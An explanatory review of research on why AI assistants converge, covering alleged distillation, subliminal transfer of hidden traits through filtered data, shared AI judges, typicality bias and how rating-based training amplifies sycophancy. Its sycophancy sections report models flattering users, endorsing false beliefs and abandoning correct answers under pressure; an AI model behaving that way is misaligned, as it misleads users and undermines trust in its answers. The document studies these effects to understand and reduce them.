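Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these claims, because Anthropic described its evidence but didn't include the records in its statement. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and used the allegations to argue for American controls on chip exports.

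Part of the dispute is about permission. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, treats the accusation as part of a long debate over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate in some cases, such as when a developer makes a smaller version of its own model. A copied answer has the same effect on training with or without permission, so permission makes no difference to how alike the models become.

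The alleged copying mainly concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It could still have affected style, because a model trained on complete answers learns their wording as well as their substance. Desai and colleagues found that leading models usually attributed the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits this explanation. But the texts they tested were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, not the kind of material Anthropic says Moonshot collected. The finding makes distillation more plausible but doesn't show that the exchanges Anthropic described caused the resemblance.

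Assistants have also introduced themselves as a rival's product, but this is weak evidence of distillation. Developers often tell an assistant its name in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Without that instruction, the model may use whichever name appears most often in similar conversations in its training data. Web pages contain many conversations with ChatGPT, so a model could learn to call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never collected answers from OpenAI. Habits that two models share but that are rare on the web would be better evidence.

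### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that a reader would not notice in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the trait. They then trained a second copy of the model on the numbers, without the instructions, and it also developed a preference for owls.

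The effect was much more reliable when teacher and student began as the same model. Blank and colleagues' explanation concerns activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts these numbers:

v = average of (activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction)

The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, so it comes to favour cats too. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

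The same explanation accounts for the weaker effect between different models, which represent ideas along different directions. Blank and colleagues took directions for ten traits from Olmo 3 and found that these directions made Olmo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits.

Even within one model, the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues studied LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. At the best LoRA setting, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. Without the system prompt, it did so in 12.9 per cent, compared with a baseline of 8.9 per cent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's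 parameters.

Newer experiments contradict parts of both accounts. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the effect could survive training of the full model, and that some of it passed between models with different starting points. They used small base models, mostly 160-million-parameter Pythia models and small versions of Olmo. For each pairing, they counted how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

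| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and Olmo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is far stronger and more reliable with one. Much of the signal can be a slight bias towards certain numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred with the same frequencies, these still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in Olmo.

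Subliminal learning is a real causal effect but a poor explanation for similarity between GPT, Claude and Gemini, which have different base models. It is more relevant when separate groups build assistants on the same open base model. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. A filter can miss hints of a preference in prose, so those results may involve ordinary imitation.

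### One judge for many models

A developer can also adopt another company's preferences by using that company's model as a judge. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a preference dataset first released in 2023, is an influential early example. It contains 63,967 requests, each answered by four models drawn from a pool of 17, for a total of nearly 256,000 answers. GPT-4 compared the four answers to each request side by side, scored them from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave reasons for its scores.

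Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same families in their pool, so that a family's writing style would not always come with good answers. But the pool also included GPT-4, which therefore scored some of its own answers. The researchers trained a reward model on the scores and used it to improve a Llama-based assistant. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists UltraFeedback among four widely used preference datasets, so GPT-4's judgements have probably influenced many models that OpenAI did not build.

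GPT-4's preferences partly match people's. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So if two assistants trained on these scores became more alike, preferences that GPT-4 shares with people could explain some of the similarity.

Some commercial developers may share judges too. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, in effect using it as a reward model. If so, Claude's preferences could have influenced DeepSeek's models even if DeepSeek never trained them to imitate Claude's answers.

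A shared judge moves models in the same direction, but doesn't always make them more alike. Suppose that one assistant uses bullet points in 20 per cent of its answers and another in 60 per cent, and that the judge adds 1 to the score of any answer that has them. Under the ideal formula for reinforcement learning, an optimisation pressure of 1 raises the shares to about 40 and 80 per cent, so the gap is still 40 percentage points. A pressure of 4 raises them to 93 and 99 per cent, which nearly closes the gap. Evidence that developers use similar judges is therefore not enough to show that their models converge, because convergence also depends on how hard each developer optimises the scores.

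### What the judges favour

If AI judges reward style as well as accuracy and usefulness, sharing them can spread that style between developers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges reward extra length, lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen that feature. They then had the model rewrite the result without the feature, so that both versions contained any incidental changes caused by rewriting. For a question about exercise, the sycophantic version began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

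Four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the versions. Three people also judged each pair. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, whereas people preferred it 33.7 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. The reward models chose lists 89.5 per cent of the time, and people chose them about as often.

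AI judges favoured the sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Reward models favoured it no more often than people did. A developer that replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore change which habits it rewards.

All four reward models were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, the Skywork dataset, although their base models came from Google and Meta. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into strong preferences. For the rewritten answers, greater length correlated at 0.67 with the reward model's choices and at −0.09 with people's.

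Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the Skywork choices as human ones, but *Verbalized Sampling* describes the dataset as a hybrid rather than purely human ratings. Some of the imbalance could therefore come from earlier AI judgements. A reward model might then inherit preferences from another developer's model even when its own developer believes the ratings came from people.

A further experiment shows that preference data influence a reward model's preferences. The researchers added training examples in which the preferred answer lacked the unwanted feature and the rejected answer had it. Reward models' choices then conflicted with the human majority in 32.5 per cent of comparisons on average, down from 39.4 per cent. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. The experiment tests the causal effect of preference data on reward models, but it doesn't show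 how an assistant trained with the corrected reward models would behave.

Other studies find similar preferences in other judges. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) tested five strong reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The reward models also favoured styles specific to particular models.

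That last bias, a preference for one model's style, could make other assistants sound like that model, whereas a general preference for lists would give every assistant more lists. An AI judge that favoured its own writing would also make other assistants sound like it. Fein and colleagues' result shows that reward models can favour a particular model's style, but it doesn't show that AI judges generally prefer their own writing.

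### When people disagree about the best answer

A single score is a particular problem when several answers are equally good. In the hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs. They compared people's average ratings with scores from six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. The language models' scores were based on how well each one predicted the answer.

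The judges' scores matched people's less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that judges don't handle varied tastes well. But part of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge. Suppose answers' average human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's score equals that average plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The correlation between the two is 0.71. Among answers whose average human ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the judge's errors are no larger. The test therefore doesn't show that judges are especially poor at open-ended questions.

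Even so, the result matters for training, because a judge can score one story well above another when 13 of 25 people prefer the first and 12 prefer the second. Reinforcement learning would then make the first story's style more common. If several developers used the same judge, they might all favour the same story.

### Tastes that raters have in common

Developers could avoid AI judges and still teach their models similar preferences, because their human raters might like the same things. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a continuing study in which people compare AI models, found that demographics explain about 1 per cent of how people judge. It also found that predictions of people's choices were right at most 66 per cent of the time, so individuals still differ considerably. Averaging many ratings would hide most of those differences and could give two developers similar results even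 if they hired different people. Prolific sells access to research participants, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a more specific shared taste, which they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. The researchers express this as

r = r_true + α·log(p) + noise

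Here r is the answer's reward, r_true is its real usefulness, and p is its probability under a base model, used as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters favour typical wording even when it makes the answer no more useful.

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The researchers tested whether raters gave a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5. An answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability between it and the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

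In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. The rate was about 57 to 60 per cent for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the answers, so its choices show a similar tendency to people's. But these comparisons did not account for correctness. Even the HelpSteer result may partly reflect real quality, because clear writing can be both more helpful and more probable than confused writing of equal accuracy.

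### How a mild preference narrows the answers

Typicality bias can greatly reduce variety because reinforcement learning strengthens it. In the notation used earlier, where β is the optimisation pressure, an answer's new probability is proportional to

p^γ · e^(β·r_true), with γ = 1 + α·β

Zhang and colleagues write this as α/β because their β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model, is the inverse of the pressure. When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only p^γ changes their shares. Any γ above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

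Suppose a base model, asked to name a tree, answers "oak" 50 per cent of the time, "maple" 30 per cent and "pine" 20 per cent. With α = 0.57 and a pressure of 1, γ is 1.57, and the shares become 59, 27 and 14 per cent. With a pressure of 10, γ is 6.7 and oak's share rises to about 97 per cent. Raters who only mildly prefer typical answers could therefore produce a model that almost always gives the same answer.

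This calculation is less convincing for long answers. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. These are equal for a one-token answer, but for a 100-token answer the average is one hundredth of the total, so the same α would give γ = 1 + 0.57·β/100. At a pressure of β = 10, γ would be only about 1.06, which would hardly change the shares of competing answers. Typicality bias may still influence long answers, but the measured α does not show how much.

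The formula also describes each model separately, so two models become more alike only if the same answers are typical of both. This is often the case, because base models share many of their most common answers. But the Olmo 3 base model usually compared time to a thief, while the Llama base model usually compared it to a river. If training simply strengthened each model's most common answer, the two models would become less alike. Human raters might instead find the river more familiar and reward it in both. Olmo did favour the river after post-training, but its training also included another assistant's answers, which could explain the change equally well.

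Zhang and colleagues show that the bias exists and derive its expected effect, but they do not compare models trained with and without it. They do test a remedy: instead of asking for one joke about coffee, they ask for five jokes with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. Much of the variety evidently survives post-training, but the improvement doesn't show why direct requests produce such similar answers.

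More ratings from the same kinds of people would not necessarily help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, because the bias comes from the raters and not from a shortage of data. Supervised fine-tuning offers more scope to correct it. In the same study, fine-tuned models sometimes varied more than the target texts and sometimes less, depending on the model and dataset, and fine-tuning could bring their variety closer to the target whether it had been too high or too low.

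### Telling the influences apart

These influences are hard to separate in finished assistants. Olmo 3 learned from both GPT answers and GPT judgements, so either could explain a resemblance to GPT. Human tastes that had already influenced GPT could also contribute. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible reasons for the similarities they found, but do not establish the cause.

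Sun and colleagues' experiment could be adapted into a better test. Researchers could give two different base models their own example answers, then train both with either the same judge or different judges. If the models became more alike only with the same judge, the judge would be the likely cause. Repeating the comparison with separate groups of human raters would show how much similarity comes from common human taste. The researchers would need to keep the optimisation pressure constant, since strongly optimised models may look more alike simply because they have reached the limit of the same habit.

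## How training on ratings can increase agreement and flattery

Raters may prefer agreement as well as familiar wording. If they sometimes choose an answer because it supports what the user already believes, an assistant trained on their choices could learn to endorse false beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. The models gave more positive feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

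To find out whether raters had rewarded such behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature influenced the raters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

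Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that best fits the raters' choices. The model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices that were not used to fit it. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest influences, but even the strongest changed an answer's chance of being chosen by only about 6 percentage points. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

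A second test used 266 common misconceptions. Each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so it was about as persuasive a case for the falsehood as the model could make. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this answer above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the user's mistake than to the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access usually chose the correction with an explanation too, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

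These crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's misconception, so they had little reason to feel flattered. Many probably couldn't tell which answer was true. Using better-informed raters would help with that problem, but it wouldn't stop raters from choosing an answer they know is wrong because it is kind.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

Agreeing with a user who is right is good, so a preference for agreement is harmful only in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases from the rest in three sets of human choices. It used a language model to classify whether each user's claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. On a separate sample, the model's classifications of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of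 three human judges 92 per cent of the time.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. Some of that preference was justified, since for valid factual claims in HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one.

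The datasets differ most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For these, the same margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Whether human ratings reward sycophancy therefore depends partly on how a developer collects them.

As one explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own requests, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Chatbot Arena users rate answers to their own requests, and the large margin on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But across all claims HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in topics and in the models that wrote the answers. A proper test would have the people who wrote the requests and independent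 raters judge the same answers.

### When training amplifies the preference

A preference of 55 or 59 per cent looks too weak to matter much, but training can enlarge it. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens, starting from the ideal formula for reinforcement learning:

p_new(y) = p(y) · e^(β·r(y)) / Z

As before, p is an answer's old probability, r is its score and β is the optimisation pressure. Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the old model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

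Let A(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of A is then the rate of agreement. After training, this rate is the old model's average of A·e^(β·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate gives the theorem:

new rate − old rate = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the old model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have larger weights e^(β·r), on average, than corrections do. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it is overrepresented among the old model's high-scoring answers. The same equation holds for any other trait, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

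Because A is always 0 or 1, the equation simplifies to

new rate − old rate = a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where a is the old rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ that of the corrections. The factor a(1 − a) is close to zero for a model that almost never endorses the false belief, so a biased reward has little effect on questions the model already answers firmly.

When the pressure is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections, and falls if they have a lower one. The difference between the two averages is the reward gap. Under strong pressure, a few exceptional answers can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95 per cent of corrections score 0 and the other 5 per cent score 3, so the average correction scores 0.15. If the model initially agrees 40 per cent of the time, a pressure of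 1 raises agreement to 48 per cent, but a pressure of 2 lowers it to 19 per cent because most of the model's answers are now the corrections that score 3.

### How raters create the reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction affect the gap. For each of these pairs, let P be the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds:

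B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

B equals the reward gap if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately. If the model fits them badly, B and the gap can have opposite signs, though a large enough B still guarantees a positive gap.

B can be negative even when raters prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60 per cent of their comparisons, but the tenth wins only 1 per cent. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, yet B is about −0.09, so weak training makes agreement less common. Most studies of preference data count how often raters prefer agreement. This method can give the wrong answer about whether training increases or reduces agreement when a few answers lose almost every comparison.

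### One round and several

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another. Suppose that a model agrees with a false belief 40 per cent of the time and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7. The odds rise from 40:60 to about 109:60, so the model now agrees 65 per cent of the time.

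The theorem covers only this one round. As an illustration, suppose a second round starts from the trained model, with the same raters and pressure, and the penalty now limits how far the model moves from that new starting point.

| Round | Raters prefer agreement 55% of the time | Raters prefer correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 20% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

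A small preference can have a large effect over repeated rounds, but a single round with stronger pressure can have the same effect. Three rounds with β = 5 give the same result as one round with β = 15. In the earlier toy equation, with the log-odds of agreement as the trait, k is 1 and c is about 1. Each round keeps the log-odds from the previous round and adds the same amount, so they rise steadily without accelerating.

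The illustration also depends on what each round starts from. If the penalty always measured change from the original model, further rounds would leave agreement at 65 per cent. Agreement would also stop building up across rounds if a developer started again from a new base model, unless the old model's answers or ratings went into the new training data. If the model initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the first round would raise this to 2.7 per cent.

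### Choosing the best of several answers

A reward model can also change behaviour without any further training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a request and the software returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues derive a matching result:

new rate − old rate = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

An answer's rank, U, is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the reward gap has no direct effect. If a model agrees 40 per cent of the time and every agreeing answer scores above every correction, the highest-scoring of four answers is a correction only when all four are corrections, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent. Agreement therefore rises to 87 per cent, even if the scores differ by only a thousandth of a point. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, which weakens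 the effect.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the facts. Three public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

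They then applied best-of-N selection to a separate supervised fine-tuned model. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, selection increased sycophancy as N grew. On the other prompts it reduced sycophancy, which matches the theory. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned version.

The test of direction is convincing because the researchers measured the reward gap on one model's answers and the change in behaviour on another's. The figure of 30 to 40 per cent is less certain, because the two groups of answers came from different instructions, and the supportive ones may have scored well for an encouraging tone or more assertive wording. The reward models had only about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, while commercial ones are often much larger.

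Results from Anthropic's own training were similarly mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from an older Claude model, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so ratings can't be the only cause.

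In a harder test, they told the older model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to select from 4,096 of its answers. On the most difficult misconceptions, the reward model still chose a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect judge, which always prefers a truthful answer, would have done so about 25 per cent of the time. So in about half the cases, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

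### When an AI judge supplies the ratings

Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove the bias, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges favour agreeable answers more than people do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a judge's written instructions could pass such a preference on to a model. They had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness and empathy. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria rewarded it. The criteria for social harmony, for example, favoured answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

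For each value, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, one with criteria that emphasised the value and one with criteria that emphasised its opposite. They used GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to a request and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO divides each score's distance from that average by the spread of the group's scores. If the scores slightly but consistently favour agreement, the effect on training can therefore be large when the answers are otherwise equally good.

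After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points more common in copies whose criteria emphasised a value than in their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. By the end, it was more common in the copy with the emphasised value in all 20 pairs, and emphasising supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points.

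This is direct evidence that training amplifies a preference in the judge's criteria, but the effect is small. The average rate was 39.9 per cent with the value emphasised, 36.9 per cent with its opposite emphasised and 37.9 per cent with neutral criteria. The researchers had also selected the 20 values from thousands because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 at random instead, the differences went in both directions.

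### A penalty that cancels the reward gap

If a developer can't remove the bias from its ratings, it can subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

corrected score = r − λ·A, with λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed and λ is zero. In the example with the 55 per cent preference, λ is 0.20, the same as the reward gap, and agreement stays at 40 per cent. The penalty doesn't change how the model ranks corrections against each other, or agreeing answers against each other. Of all the models that satisfy the limit, this one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

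However, the penalty only prevents an increase, so the model in the example would still endorse the false belief 40 per cent of the time. It also requires a way to recognise false beliefs and agreement with them. A model can agree through selective emphasis or by not objecting, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the scores during best-of-N selection.

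### Warmth as an indirect cause

Penalising agreement would not address every cause of sycophancy, which can also increase when a developer trains for something else, such as warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took replies from real conversations and had a model rewrite them in a warmer tone while trying to keep their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

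On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness without stating one. The 11-point gap is the relevant one for sycophancy, but only about 4 of those points represent additional agreement with the user, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user gave no opinion.

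Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be responsible for the increase in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama on one test. Warm replies were shorter, but accounting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

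A likely explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to write warmly also learns some of that avoidance. The rewritten replies may also have softened some corrections, which would have the same effect. In either case, raters who reward friendliness could increase sycophancy without preferring false answers. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it used example replies instead of ratings.

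### Whether model families share a level of sycophancy

Current measurements show that models differ widely in how sycophantic they are, although they might be similarly sycophantic if most developers trained on ratings with similar biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta about 3,300 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. When the models had no background about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent.

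The models were more alike in what made them agree. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase doesn't come merely from the longer prompt. The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34 per cent on average) than with those who seemed open to it (14 per cent).

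Part of this shared direction is unavoidable, because a rate that starts near zero can hardly fall. The profiles and messages were also artificial, and the researchers wrote each message for the person described in the matching profile, so a real assistant's memory of its user could have a smaller effect.

An earlier comparison with people also found that models shared a tendency to validate users, but to different degrees. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight models on requests for personal advice and found that they offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of cases, far more often than people did. It also tested them on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault, the models approved of the behaviour in 42 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 18 to 65 per cent across models.

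Which models count as most sycophantic depends on the test. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave 11 recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the answer, and the model answered again. In the control, the user only asked for the final answer. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdict after these remarks than in the control.

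| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Across the ten models in the main analysis, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01), but different wordings of the same kind of pressure gave similar rankings (correlations above 0.8). Claude Opus 5 barely changed under either kind, so models from one developer can differ as much as models from competing developers.

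Changing a moral verdict can be reasonable rather than sycophantic, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have a correct answer. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new calculation. Counting only how often models changed their answers would not distinguish these two behaviours.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares answers from companies' chat interfaces with answers from the programming interfaces that most researchers use. The way a person reaches a model can affect how sycophantic its answers are, so measurements made through the programming interface may misstate what ordinary users of the same model see.

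Sycophancy has not risen steadily in Google's Gemini models, the only family with comparable scores over several generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for the Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for the 2.5 models and 1.48 for the 3.0 models. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically clear but small. Repeated training with the same raters and no correction would have produced a second rise, so either Google's training changed between generations or its ratings did not consistently favour agreement.

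## Whether training on ratings makes models more assertive

Raters can also reward an answer for sounding confident, whether or not it agrees with them. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) proposed that training on ratings makes models more assertive. For this to happen, raters would have to reward confident wording, reward models would have to learn that preference, and models trained on the resulting scores would have to become more assertive. The added assertiveness misleads users if confidence rises faster than accuracy. There is good evidence that reward models favour stated confidence, but the evidence for the other steps is weaker or mixed.

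### How an assertive tone hides errors

Hosking and colleagues first examined what a single quality score measures. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group marked the errors in each. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then had five models write 1,500 texts, some under a hidden instruction about tone. One instruction asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer, another asked for a cautious and uncertain one, and others varied how complex the language was. Three separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates.

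The crowdworkers missed some factual errors whatever the tone, but missed more in the assertive texts and fewer in the cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in those written without an instruction, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The instructions were meant to change only the tone, but they also changed the content. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent. Under that instruction, Cohere's model Command said it did not know about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results, but found much the same pattern when they included them. Their own checks also help account for the changes in content, because they covered the same texts that the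 crowdworkers saw. However, they acknowledge that these checks were not strictly unbiased.

This is good evidence that raters can reward assertiveness without liking it. If a confident tone hides a mistake from them, they score the answer too highly.

### How much raters favour confidence

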